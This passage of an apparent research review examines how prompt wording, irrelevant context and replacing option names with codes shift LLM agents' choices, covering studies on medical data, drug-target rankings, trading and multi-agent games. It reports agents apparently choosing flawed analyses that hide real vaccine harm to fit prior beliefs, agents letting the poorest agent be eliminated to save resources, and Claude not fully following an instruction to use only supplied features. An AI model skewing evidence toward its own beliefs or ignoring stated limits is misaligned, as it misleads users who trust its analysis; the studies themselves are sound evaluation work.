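Li and colleagues also tested a neutral plan, which kept the general guidance but replaced the sentence about priorities with a reminder that favoured neither record. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini chose A 26.7 percentage points more often with this plan than with no plan (95% interval 8.3 to 46.7), and chose B equally often. The extra A choices must have replaced other outcomes, such as reading a third record or replying without looking anything up. The neutral plan seems to have helped the agent reach one of the intended records, and the agent chose A by default.

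In the other five retail and airline comparisons, the intervals included or touched zero. The neutral plan changed the guidance, the reminders and the prompt's length at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The experiment also had no placebo rewording.

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares models' answers to a task with and without a preceding passage that the task doesn't depend on. In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets or use it on all eighty. The passage describes either failures or reliable performance in unrelated industrial workshops. Across eight models and 24 such tasks, models chose the less cautious action 43% of the time with no passage. Accounts of failure lowered this by 25 percentage points on average, and accounts of success raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol went from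 50% to under 1% after accounts of failure.

Zheng and colleagues see no reason in the passages to change the decision. That is a little too strong, because a report that new procedures often fail late is weak evidence about new procedures in general. But it is hard to see how such a report could justify a 50-point shift in a decision about greeting cards.

The tests with real opinions from Reddit included properly neutral passages. Five open models chose between two options, such as remote and office work, after reading an opinion for one side, a neutral passage about work, a neutral passage about something else, or nothing. The neutral passage about work moved choices towards remote work by 7.9 points (interval −2.2 to 16.6). The intervals for all six neutral comparisons, across three topics, included zero, so this is weak evidence that neutral passages moved choices.

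The choice of neutral passage still affected the conclusions. The next table shows the effect of each opinion, in percentage points towards the side it supports. The first row is the second row plus the neutral passage's own effect.

| Compared with | Opinion for remote work | Opinion for office work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 20.02 | 7.81 | 27.83 |
| Neutral passage about work | 12.15 | 15.68 | 27.83 |
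| Neutral passage about something else | 18.31 | 9.52 | 27.83 |

The opinion for remote work looks much stronger when the baseline has no passage, but the opinion for office work looks slightly stronger when the baseline is the neutral passage about work. The sum of the two effects is the same either way, because it equals the difference between the two opinions and the baseline cancels out, as it did with the two plans. An experimenter should therefore report the difference between the original and reversed wording first, and give the neutral result as an estimate of where the middle lies.

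Just mentioning an option can make a model more likely to choose it. In a shopping task, the five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met every requirement. Reviews of the wrong product's packaging and other irrelevant features made models more likely to choose that product, by 19 points when the reviews were positive and 17 when they were negative. A replacement such as "the desert plot has a wooden gate" may therefore favour Desert even though it doesn't mention yield. Mentioning both plots or neither is safer.

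An instruction to be objective isn't neutral either. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models to evaluate the material critically, accounts of failure had about 37% less effect. But the instruction also made the models more cautious when there was no passage to evaluate, and they chose the less cautious action 34% of the time instead of 43%. Part of their apparent resistance to the accounts came from this lower baseline, a problem Zheng and colleagues call "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness".

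All of these passages came before the task, when the models had explored nothing, so a short sentence after a long and decisive history might have much less effect.

### The same data about a vaccine and about alcohol

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, studied agents that do have evidence to examine. In his August 2026 study, an agent gets a dataset, chooses its own statistical analyses and has to answer yes or no. The numbers stay the same while the subject changes:

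- In medicine, the question is whether COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" or alcohol causes throat cancer.
- In elections, it is whether someone manipulated the 2024 vote in the United States, country X or Venezuela.
- In geopolitics, it is whether China would succeed against Taiwan, state A against an island state B, or Turkey against Cyprus.

Each of four agents analysed ten versions of each dataset five times under each description, which makes 1,800 runs.

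Yang measured the agents' prior beliefs separately, before they saw any data. He asked which of two claims was more likely, for all three pairs of claims in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims. This gives 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons per subject. The rewordings act as placebos for the measured beliefs, since a belief that depended on one phrasing would not survive the averaging. He then fitted a strength θ to each claim so that

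P(agent picks j over k) = exp(θⱼ) / [exp(θⱼ) + exp(θₖ)]

If one claim's strength is 2 higher than another's, the agent picks it about 88% of the time.

The measured beliefs mostly followed the order Yang intended, with the unnamed case in the middle. But only the separate measurement revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the unnamed state A the lowest chance of success, making the supposedly neutral description the most unfavourable of the three for that model.

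In the main medical dataset, the exposure causes cancer. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 reached that conclusion far more often when the exposure was described as alcohol than when it was described as the vaccine, with gaps of 84, 70 and 88 points. The rates for "exposure X" fell in between. In a second medical dataset, where the exposure had no effect, the gaps were smaller, at 24, 44 and 56 points. Sol's yes-or-no answers barely depended on the description in the main medical and geopolitical tasks, but they did depend on it in the election task.

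Much of this could be sensible, since alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer and a careful analyst should demand more evidence before blaming a vaccine. Yang accepts this but points out that a user who asks what the data show may not want an answer that depends on the agent's unstated beliefs.

He also looked for motivated reasoning, which he defines as searching for and judging evidence in ways that favour a prior belief. The correct analysis adjusts for patients' characteristics before the exposure. A flawed one also adjusts for doctor visits and medication after the exposure, which hides some of the harm in the main dataset and shows harm that isn't real in the second. The table shows how often each agent preferred the flawed analysis.

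| Agent | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM and Gemini chose the flawed analysis more often whenever it moved the result towards what they already believed. Claude chose it more often only when there was real harm to hide. After reaching the correct analysis, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands in the vaccine version and 1.1 in the alcohol version.

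Yang argues that beliefs about how alcohol and vaccines work would produce the same preference in both datasets, but the preferences reversed. However, an agent unsure which analysis is correct could reasonably treat an implausible result as a sign that the analysis is wrong, and a preference based on that reasoning would also reverse. The data dictionary described the later visits and medication as measured during follow-up, though, so a careful agent had less reason to be unsure. Yang himself calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

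Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the vaccine and alcohol results. GLM found harm from the vaccine in 12% of runs at first, 28% when the prompt specified the total causal effect, and 46% when the materials also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. It found harm from alcohol in every run throughout. This fits the idea that uncertainty about how to analyse the data caused part of the original gap, but a gap of 54 points remained.

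The agents repeated the whole analysis under each description, so the gaps include effects on both exploration and the final decision. Using a fixed history would separate these effects, but the experimenter would have to change words such as "vaccinated" throughout it, which is close to replacing labels with codes.

### Removing drama and removing a fact

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested neutral wording and anonymisation separately. Three agents hold different amounts of resources and decide how much to give to a common fund. If the fund falls short, a rule eliminates one of them. The rule relevant here eliminates the agent with the fewest resources, so the others can save their own resources by letting that agent die.

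The neutral version removes dramatic labels and emphasis but keeps all the information. The anonymous version removes the statement of who will be eliminated. The results come from GPT-5.1 in 17 situations, with four runs of each.

| Version of the rule | Poorest agent eliminated, one round | Poorest agent eliminated, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original, identifies the poorest agent | 81% | 87% |
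| Neutral wording | Not tested | 84% |
| Anonymous | 22% | 65% |

In the three-round game, neutral wording made no significant difference to any measured outcome under this rule. The average share of agents eliminated rose by 2 points (interval −3 to 7). This is good evidence against a large effect of dramatic wording on eliminations in this game, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one. Anonymisation lowered elimination of the poorest agent by 22 points in the same game. The 59-point drop comes from the one-round game, in which Chen didn't test neutral wording.

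Chen concludes that naming the victim causes the targeting, because the payoffs are identical in both versions. But the agents in the anonymous version don't know all the payoffs. Even a perfectly rational agent that doesn't react to the word "poorest" can't plan around the elimination of the poorest if it hasn't learned that this will happen. Anonymisation therefore removed a fact as well as a name, so comparing the two versions can't show that names influence agents more than tone does.

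The three-round game supports this reading. After the first elimination, the agents inferred who the rule was targeting in 65% of their written reasoning, and the targeting largely returned. A better test of the name would state the rule as a formula over the agents' remaining resources, so they could still work out who was at risk without reading the word "poorest".

Chen also replaced the competitive goal (survive and become the richest) with a cooperative one, and elimination of the poorest agent fell from 87% to 68%. Agents with a different goal should behave differently, so this change doesn't neutralise the wording either.

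### When the agent writes the suffix itself

Wording that favours an option can also come from the agent. In the four-room experiment on model preferences, Tagliabue and Dung filled each room with 20 letters on one theme: topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. During the opening tour, the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in one or two sentences. The program then showed the model its own descriptions at every later decision.

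A model that avoids the room of criticism may therefore be responding to the letters or to its own earlier phrase, perhaps "a room of hostile messages". This is an inference from the design, not a finding of Tagliabue and Dung.

The four edits from the farm would help tell these apart. The experimenter could freeze the history just after the tour and then delete the descriptions, replace each with "this room contains twenty letters", swap the descriptions of two rooms, or paraphrase them as a placebo. The letter previews would have to stay visible throughout. Otherwise, deleting the descriptions might remove the model's only information about the rooms, which would justify a change in its choices.

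A model has some reason to rely on its own notes, so following an exchanged description is not much of a mistake when the previews are hard to find. If the model followed the description even with the contradicting previews right beside it, that would be better evidence that the description controls the choice. The model also kept a diary during each session, so an experimenter who starts from a later point would have to edit its entries too.

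Tagliabue and Dung did vary the ending of one prompt, which they used to choose the topics for the first room. They asked models what they would most like to talk about or work on "if you could select anything" and "if given complete freedom". Claude Sonnet 4's most common theme was consciousness under both endings, with counts of 80 and 79 over 100 replies. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the count for "AI" fell from 78 under the first ending to 39 under the second, where creativity became the most common theme. In a side test with the plainer ending "if given 500 tokens to do so", Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 answered much as before, while Sonnet 3.7's answers were close to those it gave under "if you could select anything". No evidence preceded these questions, so the test only shows that the ending affected one model's stated interests much more than another's. But those interests determined which letters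 went into the room that the model was supposed to like.

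## What does replacing labels with codes reveal?

Even when a prompt ends with neutral wording, its history still contains the option names. If every harvest record begins with "Arid Desert", the agent reads the word "arid" many times before choosing. Label anonymisation replaces the names with meaningless codes in both the history and the list of options, so the agent sees the same harvests without words that hint at which plot is better. If its choices differ more between names and codes than between repeats of the same prompt, the names were influencing them.

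### From names to codes and back

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, describes a six-step procedure for anonymising tables of data. With a few changes, it also works for an agent's history:

1. List every field that could identify an option, including abbreviations, descriptions, file names and the agent's own notes.
2. Draw new codes at random for each run, so that a model's liking for a particular letter doesn't always favour the same option.
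3. Replace each name with its code everywhere, in the history and in the options.
4. Give the names and the codes the same number of tokens where possible, as Xu and colleagues did with their readable and opaque labels.
5. Run the named and coded versions in separate sessions, several times each, so that the agent never sees both.
6. Map the codes in the answers back to the original names and compare the two sets of decisions.

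On the farm, with invented harvests and answers, the result might look like this:

| | Named run | Coded run 1 | Coded run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Arid Desert: 8 sacks; Productive Grassland: 3 sacks | K: 8 sacks; T: 3 sacks | T: 8 sacks; K: 3 sacks |
| Options | Productive Grassland or Arid Desert | T or K | K or T |
| Answer | Productive Grassland | K | T |
| Answer after mapping back | Productive Grassland | Arid Desert | Arid Desert |

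K stands for the desert plot in one coded run and for the grassland plot in the other. An agent that chose K for the letter itself would have picked a different plot in each run.

Finding every identifying field takes some care, because numbers can also identify an option. In Cuccarese's example, a gene with mutations in 42% of colorectal cancers is almost certainly KRAS, whatever code replaces its name. He suggests rescaling such numbers, grouping them into broad ranges or leaving them out.

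The names of actions and tools can also create expectations. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces them with either synonyms or codes, so "search" becomes "query" or "z1". The synonym serves as a control because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If an agent does as badly with "query" as with "z1", the problem may be unfamiliar wording rather than missing meaning.

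The codes themselves can hurt an agent's performance. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compared three kinds of code in a game where an agent has to open all the locked doors in a vault. Claude Opus played 40 games with each kind. It won 26 games with single letters for the objects, 24 with invented words such as "mifkand", and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". With the random strings, it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. With the invented words, it sometimes made up a fantasy story, including a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault.

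Someone who had tested only the random strings might have concluded that the agent needed meaningful names, when in fact it had trouble copying the codes. Random strings don't always cause this problem. In Austin and colleagues' farm bandit, Qwen and Gemini did as well as UCB with codes such as f4tjo5.

### Rankings of drug targets and shares

Cuccarese developed the procedure while building a system that looks for new cancer drug targets. For each of four cancers, a scoring program selected 100 candidate genes. Claude then received a table with seven numerical features of each gene, such as how often tumours carry a mutation in it, and had to rank the best 20 using only those features. It ranked them once with the gene names and once, in a separate session, with the names replaced by codes such as Gene_088.

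| Cancer | Genes on both lists | Approved drug targets on each list |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| Colorectal | 18 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Pancreatic | 16 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 of 20 | 3 of 3 |

The two lists shared 84% of their genes on average. Two random lists of 20 from the same 100 genes would share about four, or 20%, so most of each ranking did not depend on seeing the names.

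Well-known genes tended to rise when Claude saw their names. In glioblastoma, PTEN went from 15th to third, while DPP8, a more obscure gene with very strong features, fell from third to ninth. In colorectal cancer, KRAS rose from fifth to first. Part of Claude's justification was that drugs that inhibit KRAS have succeeded, which the table didn't mention. Cuccarese accepts that such knowledge may improve a ranking, and he doesn't claim the coded rankings are better. But Claude was told to use only the features, and the comparison shows it didn't fully comply.

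It's less clear how many of the changes were due to the names, because Cuccarese ran each condition only once per cancer, and two runs with the same names might also have disagreed about a few genes. He notes that the lists differed most for glioblastoma, where the data were least clear, and suggests that the model relies on memory in such cases. That is plausible, but unclear data would also make repeats of the same prompt differ more. Claude's remark about KRAS drugs is better evidence that it used outside knowledge, since it doesn't depend on counting changes.

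Recovering approved targets is a weak test of whether names help. The agent found all 11 in both conditions, so names could not have improved the result. Cuccarese had also tuned the scoring program to rank approved targets highly, so these genes probably already had strong features.

One code also seems to have failed to hide its gene. In one comparison of Claude's justifications for KRAS, Claude mentioned a "codon-12 hotspot" and mutations in the "GTPase domain" in the coded answer, though neither is among the seven features. Unless the prompt contained other information, Claude had probably recognised KRAS despite the code. If so, the difference between the rankings understates how much Claude's knowledge of KRAS affected them.

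Cuccarese repeated the comparison with shares, asking for the 20 best-value companies among about 500 in the S&P 500 index. Over five pairs of runs, the named and coded lists shared 13 companies on average (range 12 to 14). The tickers ELV and CI rose in four of the five pairs when Claude could see them, which suggests more than random variation. But Cuccarese again did not compare two named runs, so some of the roughly seven differences per pair may have occurred even without the codes. Cuccarese attributes the effect to brand recognition, but that may not be the right explanation, because ELV and CI are health insurers and not the most famous brands in the index.

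In both tests, the model read a finished table. Like fixed histories, these tests can't show which genes or companies an agent would have chosen to investigate. An earlier part of Cuccarese's system came closer to exploration. A model repeatedly rewrote the scoring program and saw how well each version ranked approved targets, without ever seeing a gene name. The average percentile of those targets rose from 68 to 82 within six generations. Models can evidently make progress on this task without names, but Cuccarese didn't run a version with gene names for comparison.

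### Clinical trials with reversed results

The evidence was much more explicit in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026, JMIR AI). Three models read about 250 cancer trials and answered in one word whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was meant to test. Windisch removed information in stages instead of replacing names with codes. The most extreme version gave the models only the DOI, a string of characters that identifies a published article.

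In two further versions, Windisch edited each abstract to reverse the result and changed as little else as possible. One version also included the original DOI, which pointed to a trial with the opposite result. The table shows accuracy, which is measured against the reversed result in the last two rows.

| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
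| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed title and abstract, original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models' answers nearly always followed the abstract, even when it contradicted the published result. Some models may have memorized the original trials, but this rarely determined their answers.

The title-only scores don't measure memory alone, because some titles state the result. A DOI contains almost no information about the result, so scores above chance are better evidence of memory there. Always answering "positive" would have been right for 58.4% of trials, which is within the 95% intervals for Gemini and Claude (57% to 69%), but it would have been wrong for every negative trial. When accuracy on positive and negative trials is averaged, uninformed guessing would score 50%. The three models scored 63%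 to 66%, so all three got some information from the DOI.

The models' answers may have come from clues in the DOI rather than from training data about the trial. A DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. To separate these explanations, Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year.

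The evidence that a DOI can sway a model against the text is weaker. Adding the original DOI lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude, which is two or three trials out of 250. Gemini recognised 92% of the reversed trials as positive, down from 96%, and Claude recognised 90%, down from 92%. Windisch describes the effect as modest, but there were only 104 reversed trials, so these drops could be due to chance.

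The models in this study did not explore and were usually shown the decisive sentence. An agent that assembles its evidence from several noisy experiments has a harder task. The result makes it unlikely that a familiar identifier will override a clear statement of the outcome, at least for these models. It provides little evidence about whether an identifier would lead an agent to look for that statement.

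### When the evidence runs out

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, varied names and evidence separately, which is closer to the crossed design on the farm. In their main medical test, Claude Opus 5 reads a dossier on the genetic evidence linking a gene to a disease and predicts whether a drug programme that completed mid-stage human trials went further. The test covers 286 gene-disease pairs.

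| Prompt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 78.3% |
| Codes and dossier | 53.1% |
| Names without the dossier | 83.6% |
| Always giving the more common answer | 52.1% |

With the codes, the agent did hardly better than it would have by always giving the more common answer. It did best with the names and no dossier. The dossier contained little useful evidence. A simple statistical model that used 17 of its genetic features was right about 50% of the time on the same pairs, so the agent could hardly have done much better from it. The test mainly shows that knowing the names improves scores on the benchmark.

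Brilli and Georgila also asked the agent to recall the recorded outcomes instead of predicting them. It answered for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them, close to the 84.9% it scored when predicting the same pairs without a dossier. The number of drug programmes it recalled also tended to rise with the number in the database, which general knowledge of biology wouldn't explain. Memory of the outcomes is therefore a likely source of its success, though this isn't proven for any particular answer, and a planned test found no clear link between recognising a pair and predicting it.

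Accuracy was lower when the prompt gave a false name than when it gave none. It fell to 20.2%, while the agent's stated confidence still averaged 71%. A score that far below 50% suggests that the false names mostly pointed to the wrong outcome and that the agent followed them. The dossier was so uninformative that this result isn't strong evidence that misleading names can outweigh good data.

Their best test of this uses 96 questions about biology papers, each with a passage that supports the answer. They removed an increasing share of the words from each passage, always keeping the mentions of genes and other entities, and ran each version with names and with codes. The last column, calculated from their results, is the odds of a correct answer with names divided by the odds with codes.

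| Words removed | Correct with names | Correct with codes | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 points | 1.3 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 points | 1.7 |

When the agent had the whole passage, it got the same questions right whether the labels were names or codes. A gap between names and codes appeared and widened as more of the passage was removed (p = 0.004 for the trend).

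This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict, since the same prior can move a probability near 50% a long way but barely move one near 99%. The ratios for the last two rows are about the same, although the gap in percentage points is larger in the last row. The agent may therefore have given the names similar weight throughout, rather than switching from reading the passage to relying on names. The effect would then be visible only when the passage didn't settle the answer. The ratios are rough, though, and the one in the second row rests on a single question.

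Other published tasks fit the same pattern. Codes did not reduce accuracy on 21 questions that supplied the genetic sequences, but on 147 questions that supplied little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, about the level of guessing. That drop isn't the agent's fault, because the codes had removed nearly all the information it could use.

Brilli and Georgila similarly warn that the codes in their study remove the meaning of a question as well as the identity of the gene, and may also make reasoning harder. The difference between named and coded runs is therefore an upper limit on how much the agent gained from recognising names. They don't claim that every named answer relied on the name, or that their results show how common such reliance is. They tested two models, both from the same company.

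They also tried to hide gene names while keeping some meaning by replacing the names with descriptions of what the genes do. But when they asked the agent to identify the genes, it found the exact name from 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with two of 72 coded prompts.

They also interpret the effect of deleting evidence cautiously. Removing the dossier raised accuracy by about five points, but it also shortened the prompt and changed its format. To check whether the agent could respond to evidence, they added a line that agreed with the true outcome 95% of the time. The agent followed it in 99% of cases. This shows that the agent can use information in the prompt, but following one explicit line is much easier than weighing a table of genetic data.

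*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives a small example in which names helped little. A model read recorded actions and observations from simple environments, with codes replacing the names of observation types. It worked out the structure of the observations in every environment, but in one environment it never identified the task. Even with the original names, one run there mistook the task for a card-matching game.

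The agents in *Identity or Evidence?* read supplied evidence and were told not to search for more, but the results on questions with missing words suggest what to expect when agents explore. An agent that explores little has to decide from an incomplete record, so names should influence its decision more than they would after a thorough search. If the names also led it to explore less, they affect the result twice. Brilli and Georgila didn't test this.

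### Trading without company names

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents BlindTrade, a trading system that anonymises companies by replacing tickers such as "AAPL" with codes such as STOCK_0026 and hiding related names in the news, such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook". Four agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash score each company on its price trend, news, risk and likelihood of a reversal. A separate neural network combines the scores, and a trading policy, trained by trial and error on past prices, picks the shares.

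From January to August 2025, BlindTrade returned 32%, compared with 8.5% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, was 1.40, and the fund's was 0.64. In a longer test that started in January 2024, BlindTrade's Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's (0.69 versus 1.06), mainly because BlindTrade did poorly in the rising market of 2024.

Neither test shows what effect anonymisation had because, as Jeon and Lee acknowledge, they never ran the system with the real names. A profit with codes in place of names shows that the system can make money without seeing tickers, but the named version might have made more, less or the same. The language model also contributed only part of the result. When Jeon and Lee removed its scores and reasoning and used ordinary price indicators instead, the Sharpe ratio for 2025 fell from 1.40 to 1.14.

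They did check that the system's scores carried real information by shuffling them among the companies. The already weak correlation between scores and later returns fell from 0.015 to almost zero. This shows that it mattered which company received which score, but the scores could still have come from memory rather than market data, because shuffling would also destroy the predictive value of a score based on recognising Apple behind its code.

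The returns are therefore much weaker evidence about names than the paired comparisons by Cuccarese or by Brilli and Georgila. They also provide little evidence about exploration by language models, because the four agents score data the system gives them and the trained policy makes the trades.

### Do these results carry over to exploration?

Most of the tests in this section that compared names with codes supplied the model's evidence. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* is the exception. Its agents gather information themselves, for example by searching an online shop, but it replaced the names of actions and tools, not the names of options. The closest evidence on option names comes from studies that used codes from the first step. In the chemical experiments of Akke and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand far more often when unrelated words replaced the real names and descriptions.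 A test that gave the model a finished table of ligands to rank could not have shown this effect, because the table would already have contained the results that GPT-5.4 rarely collected.

Agents may still explore poorly when codes replace labels. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models long-division problems and between four and 20 tools, one of which would return the answer. The tools had single-letter names and identical descriptions. Qwen3.5 27B found the right tool in only 2% of cases and mostly did the division by hand, successfully in 157 of 180 runs. When the prompt said that one tool could solve the problem, it found the tool in 60% of cases. The names can't explain the increase, since they were equally meaningless under both prompts. The model apparently skipped the tools because it could usually divide without them, which was reasonable. The experiment didn't include ordinary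 tool names, so it doesn't measure how much they would have helped or misled the model.

In biology, several experiments with exploring agents changed the evidence but kept the real names. The agent in *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) picks genes to switch off in repeated rounds of simulated experiments. One test hid either the goal of the experiment or all the earlier results. Knowing the goal helped more in the early rounds, seeing the results helped more later, and having both worked best. Hiding the goal makes gene names less useful, because the agent no longer knows what effect the genes should have. But the agent still sees the names, so hiding the goal only partly substitutes for replacing them with codes.

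*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), the study by Gupta and colleagues that found that shuffling results had little effect, concludes that prior knowledge mainly determined the models' choices. That conclusion needs a second comparison, because an agent unaffected by changes to the results may be relying on gene names or following a fixed search habit unrelated to them. Replacing the gene names with codes would help tell these apart.

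The claim about feedback may not hold for newer models either. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) kept the list of genes that each model had tried but removed the labels showing which had produced the desired effect. Every model did worse without those labels, so all of them had been using the results, though the test doesn't show how much they relied on the gene names.

An experimenter could measure that with the same swap as on the farm, replacing names with codes (or codes with names) just before the final decision. But some notes an agent wrote under the real names may be impossible to put into codes without changing their meaning.

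## When does anonymisation give the wrong answer?

Suppose an agent picks Grassland when it sees the plots' names and Desert when codes replace them. The name "Arid Desert" may have discouraged it, but the switch could have other causes. The codes may have removed something the agent needed to interpret the harvests. The agent may favour one of the codes or its place in the list, or it may change some of its answers after any rewording. An unchanged choice can also mislead, because an agent that recognises an option despite its code still has the expectations that came with the name.

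### When the code hides a fact the agent needs

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The news suggests deeper trouble if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may suggest careful cost control if it is a profitable technology company. Once codes replace the company's name and the number, both announcements read "FIRM.1 announced it will lay off NUMBER.1 employees".

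The company's name affects the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule as well as the prior odds, because the same layoffs are stronger evidence of trouble at one company than at the other. On the farm, the plot's name doesn't change the strength of the evidence from eight sacks of grain. With companies, an agent that changes its answer when codes replace the names may have been using the evidence properly.

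Wu and colleagues tested this on transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit rating. It did the same for two anonymised versions, one with placeholders for names and numbers and one that a language model had masked and paraphrased. The calls in the main test took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the outcomes. The scores from the original transcripts predicted the next year's downgrades best. When a regression included those scores, adding the scores from the anonymised versions did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount.

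To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the model rate ten risk factors and quote a passage in support of each rating. About 41% of the lost predictive power came from cases where the codes removed the reason for a rating or led the model to quote a different passage. About 59% came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but rated the risk differently.

Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and executives recovered much more of the original signal than restoring places did, but no single category recovered all of it. Part of this loss is avoidable, because anonymising an agent's history would normally leave the results visible.

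They also propose an "anonymization gap" to show which documents the codes affected most. Let R be the score with names and A the score with codes, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The gap is then

gap = |A − ρR|

If ρ is 0.8, a company that scores 1.5 with its name should score about 1.2 with a code in place of the name. If it scores 0.2 instead, the gap is 1.0. The anonymised scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large. Calculating the gap doesn't require knowing what happened to the company, so the gap alone can't distinguish lost information from a removed bias.

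Replacing names with codes can cause errors on much simpler tasks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five older models on 11 benchmarks with and without codes. One school science question asks when a solar eclipse occurs. The correct option is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. When the anonymisation program replaced "Earth" with LOC-1 and "Sun" with LOC-2, a model switched to the option that LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2.

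Deußer and colleagues say that removing key names can make it impossible to identify the right answer. In this case the codes made the question harder, but it could still be answered. If LOC-1 and LOC-2 are the Earth and the Sun, the correct option describes a solar eclipse whichever code stands for which, and the word "Moon" remained as a clue. Another question did become unanswerable. It asked whether the euro had risen after going from $1.36 to $1.40, and the program hid both prices.

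The loss depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, which tests whether a model can find answers in supplied documents, but stayed at 0.70 on a set of reasoning puzzles with nearly as many names per question. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, four of the five models improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names there trigger false associations. They also conclude that anonymisation lowers the scores of more capable models more, but the weakest model scored zero on two benchmarks even with the names, so its scores there could not fall.

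In programming, a name can be part of the specification. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that replacing one descriptive function name with a neutral word lowered pass rates by 15 to 21 percentage points. The original name helped models cope well when most of the description was missing, but it did harm when the description's meaning had changed. In one such test, models adapted in only 54% of cases.

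The best way to avoid a wrong answer is to separate the label from the facts it conveys. If a company's financial health matters, the experimenter can write it into both the named and the coded version. Each entity also needs its own code. On the reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with consistent, distinct codes but only 0.52 when a single marker replaced every name. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference. Before running the agent, the experimenter should check that a person or a simple program can still solve the coded task.

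### When the agent sees through the code

The opposite problem arises when the remaining details identify the entity. Suppose a list of 500 companies includes 30 retailers. A record for "FIRM-1" that gives its sector and its revenue to the nearest million dollars probably fits only one of them. If the record gives only its sector and that it is in the top third of retailers by revenue, ten companies fit. But if one retailer is several times larger than any other, even the description "by far the largest retailer" identifies it.

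This makes names look less important than they are. Suppose that seeing the real names shifts an agent's choices by 30 points, and that in 80% of coded runs it recognises the companies and chooses as if it had seen their names. The comparison between names and codes then shows an effect of only

(1 − 0.8) × 30 = 6 points

The agent seems to depend less on names when the codes hide the companies poorly. Wu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, which found that models can often work out the companies and dates in masked financial text from the context. Anonymisation can therefore remove useful information and still fail to hide the company.

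An experimenter can test whether a model recognises anonymised entities by asking it, in a separate session, to identify the entity behind each coded record. The answers need a baseline, because models sometimes claim to recognise things that don't exist. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three commercial models about 995 public figures and a set of matched control names. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know a specific person behind 20% of the invented names, and GPT-5.6 Luna behind 15%. Light disguises worked poorly. After one small edit to a famous name, the three models still linked it to the real person in 66 to 95% of cases.

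A model can recognise an entity without using prior knowledge about it. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in facts about the famous person only about 1% of the time when given those slightly altered names. A successful identification therefore shows only that the codes could have failed to keep prior knowledge out of the model's answers.

Grouping numbers into broad ranges makes recognition harder, but the agent may need the exact numbers as evidence. Where possible, it's better to invent entities whose features match nothing real, as in the farm example. With real companies, an experimenter can use events from after the model's training data ended. The model may still recognise the company and rely on associations from training, but the training data won't include what happened.

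### When the code or its position attracts the agent

Sorting the farm's options alphabetically puts "Arid Desert" before "Productive Grassland". If Desert is coded as Q2 and Grassland as K7, Grassland comes first. An agent that tends to pick the first option may then change its choice even if the names meant nothing to it.

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) ran a pilot test of such preferences in Claude 3 Haiku, using four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They removed the answer labels, shuffled the options, or did both. The table gives the model's accuracy.

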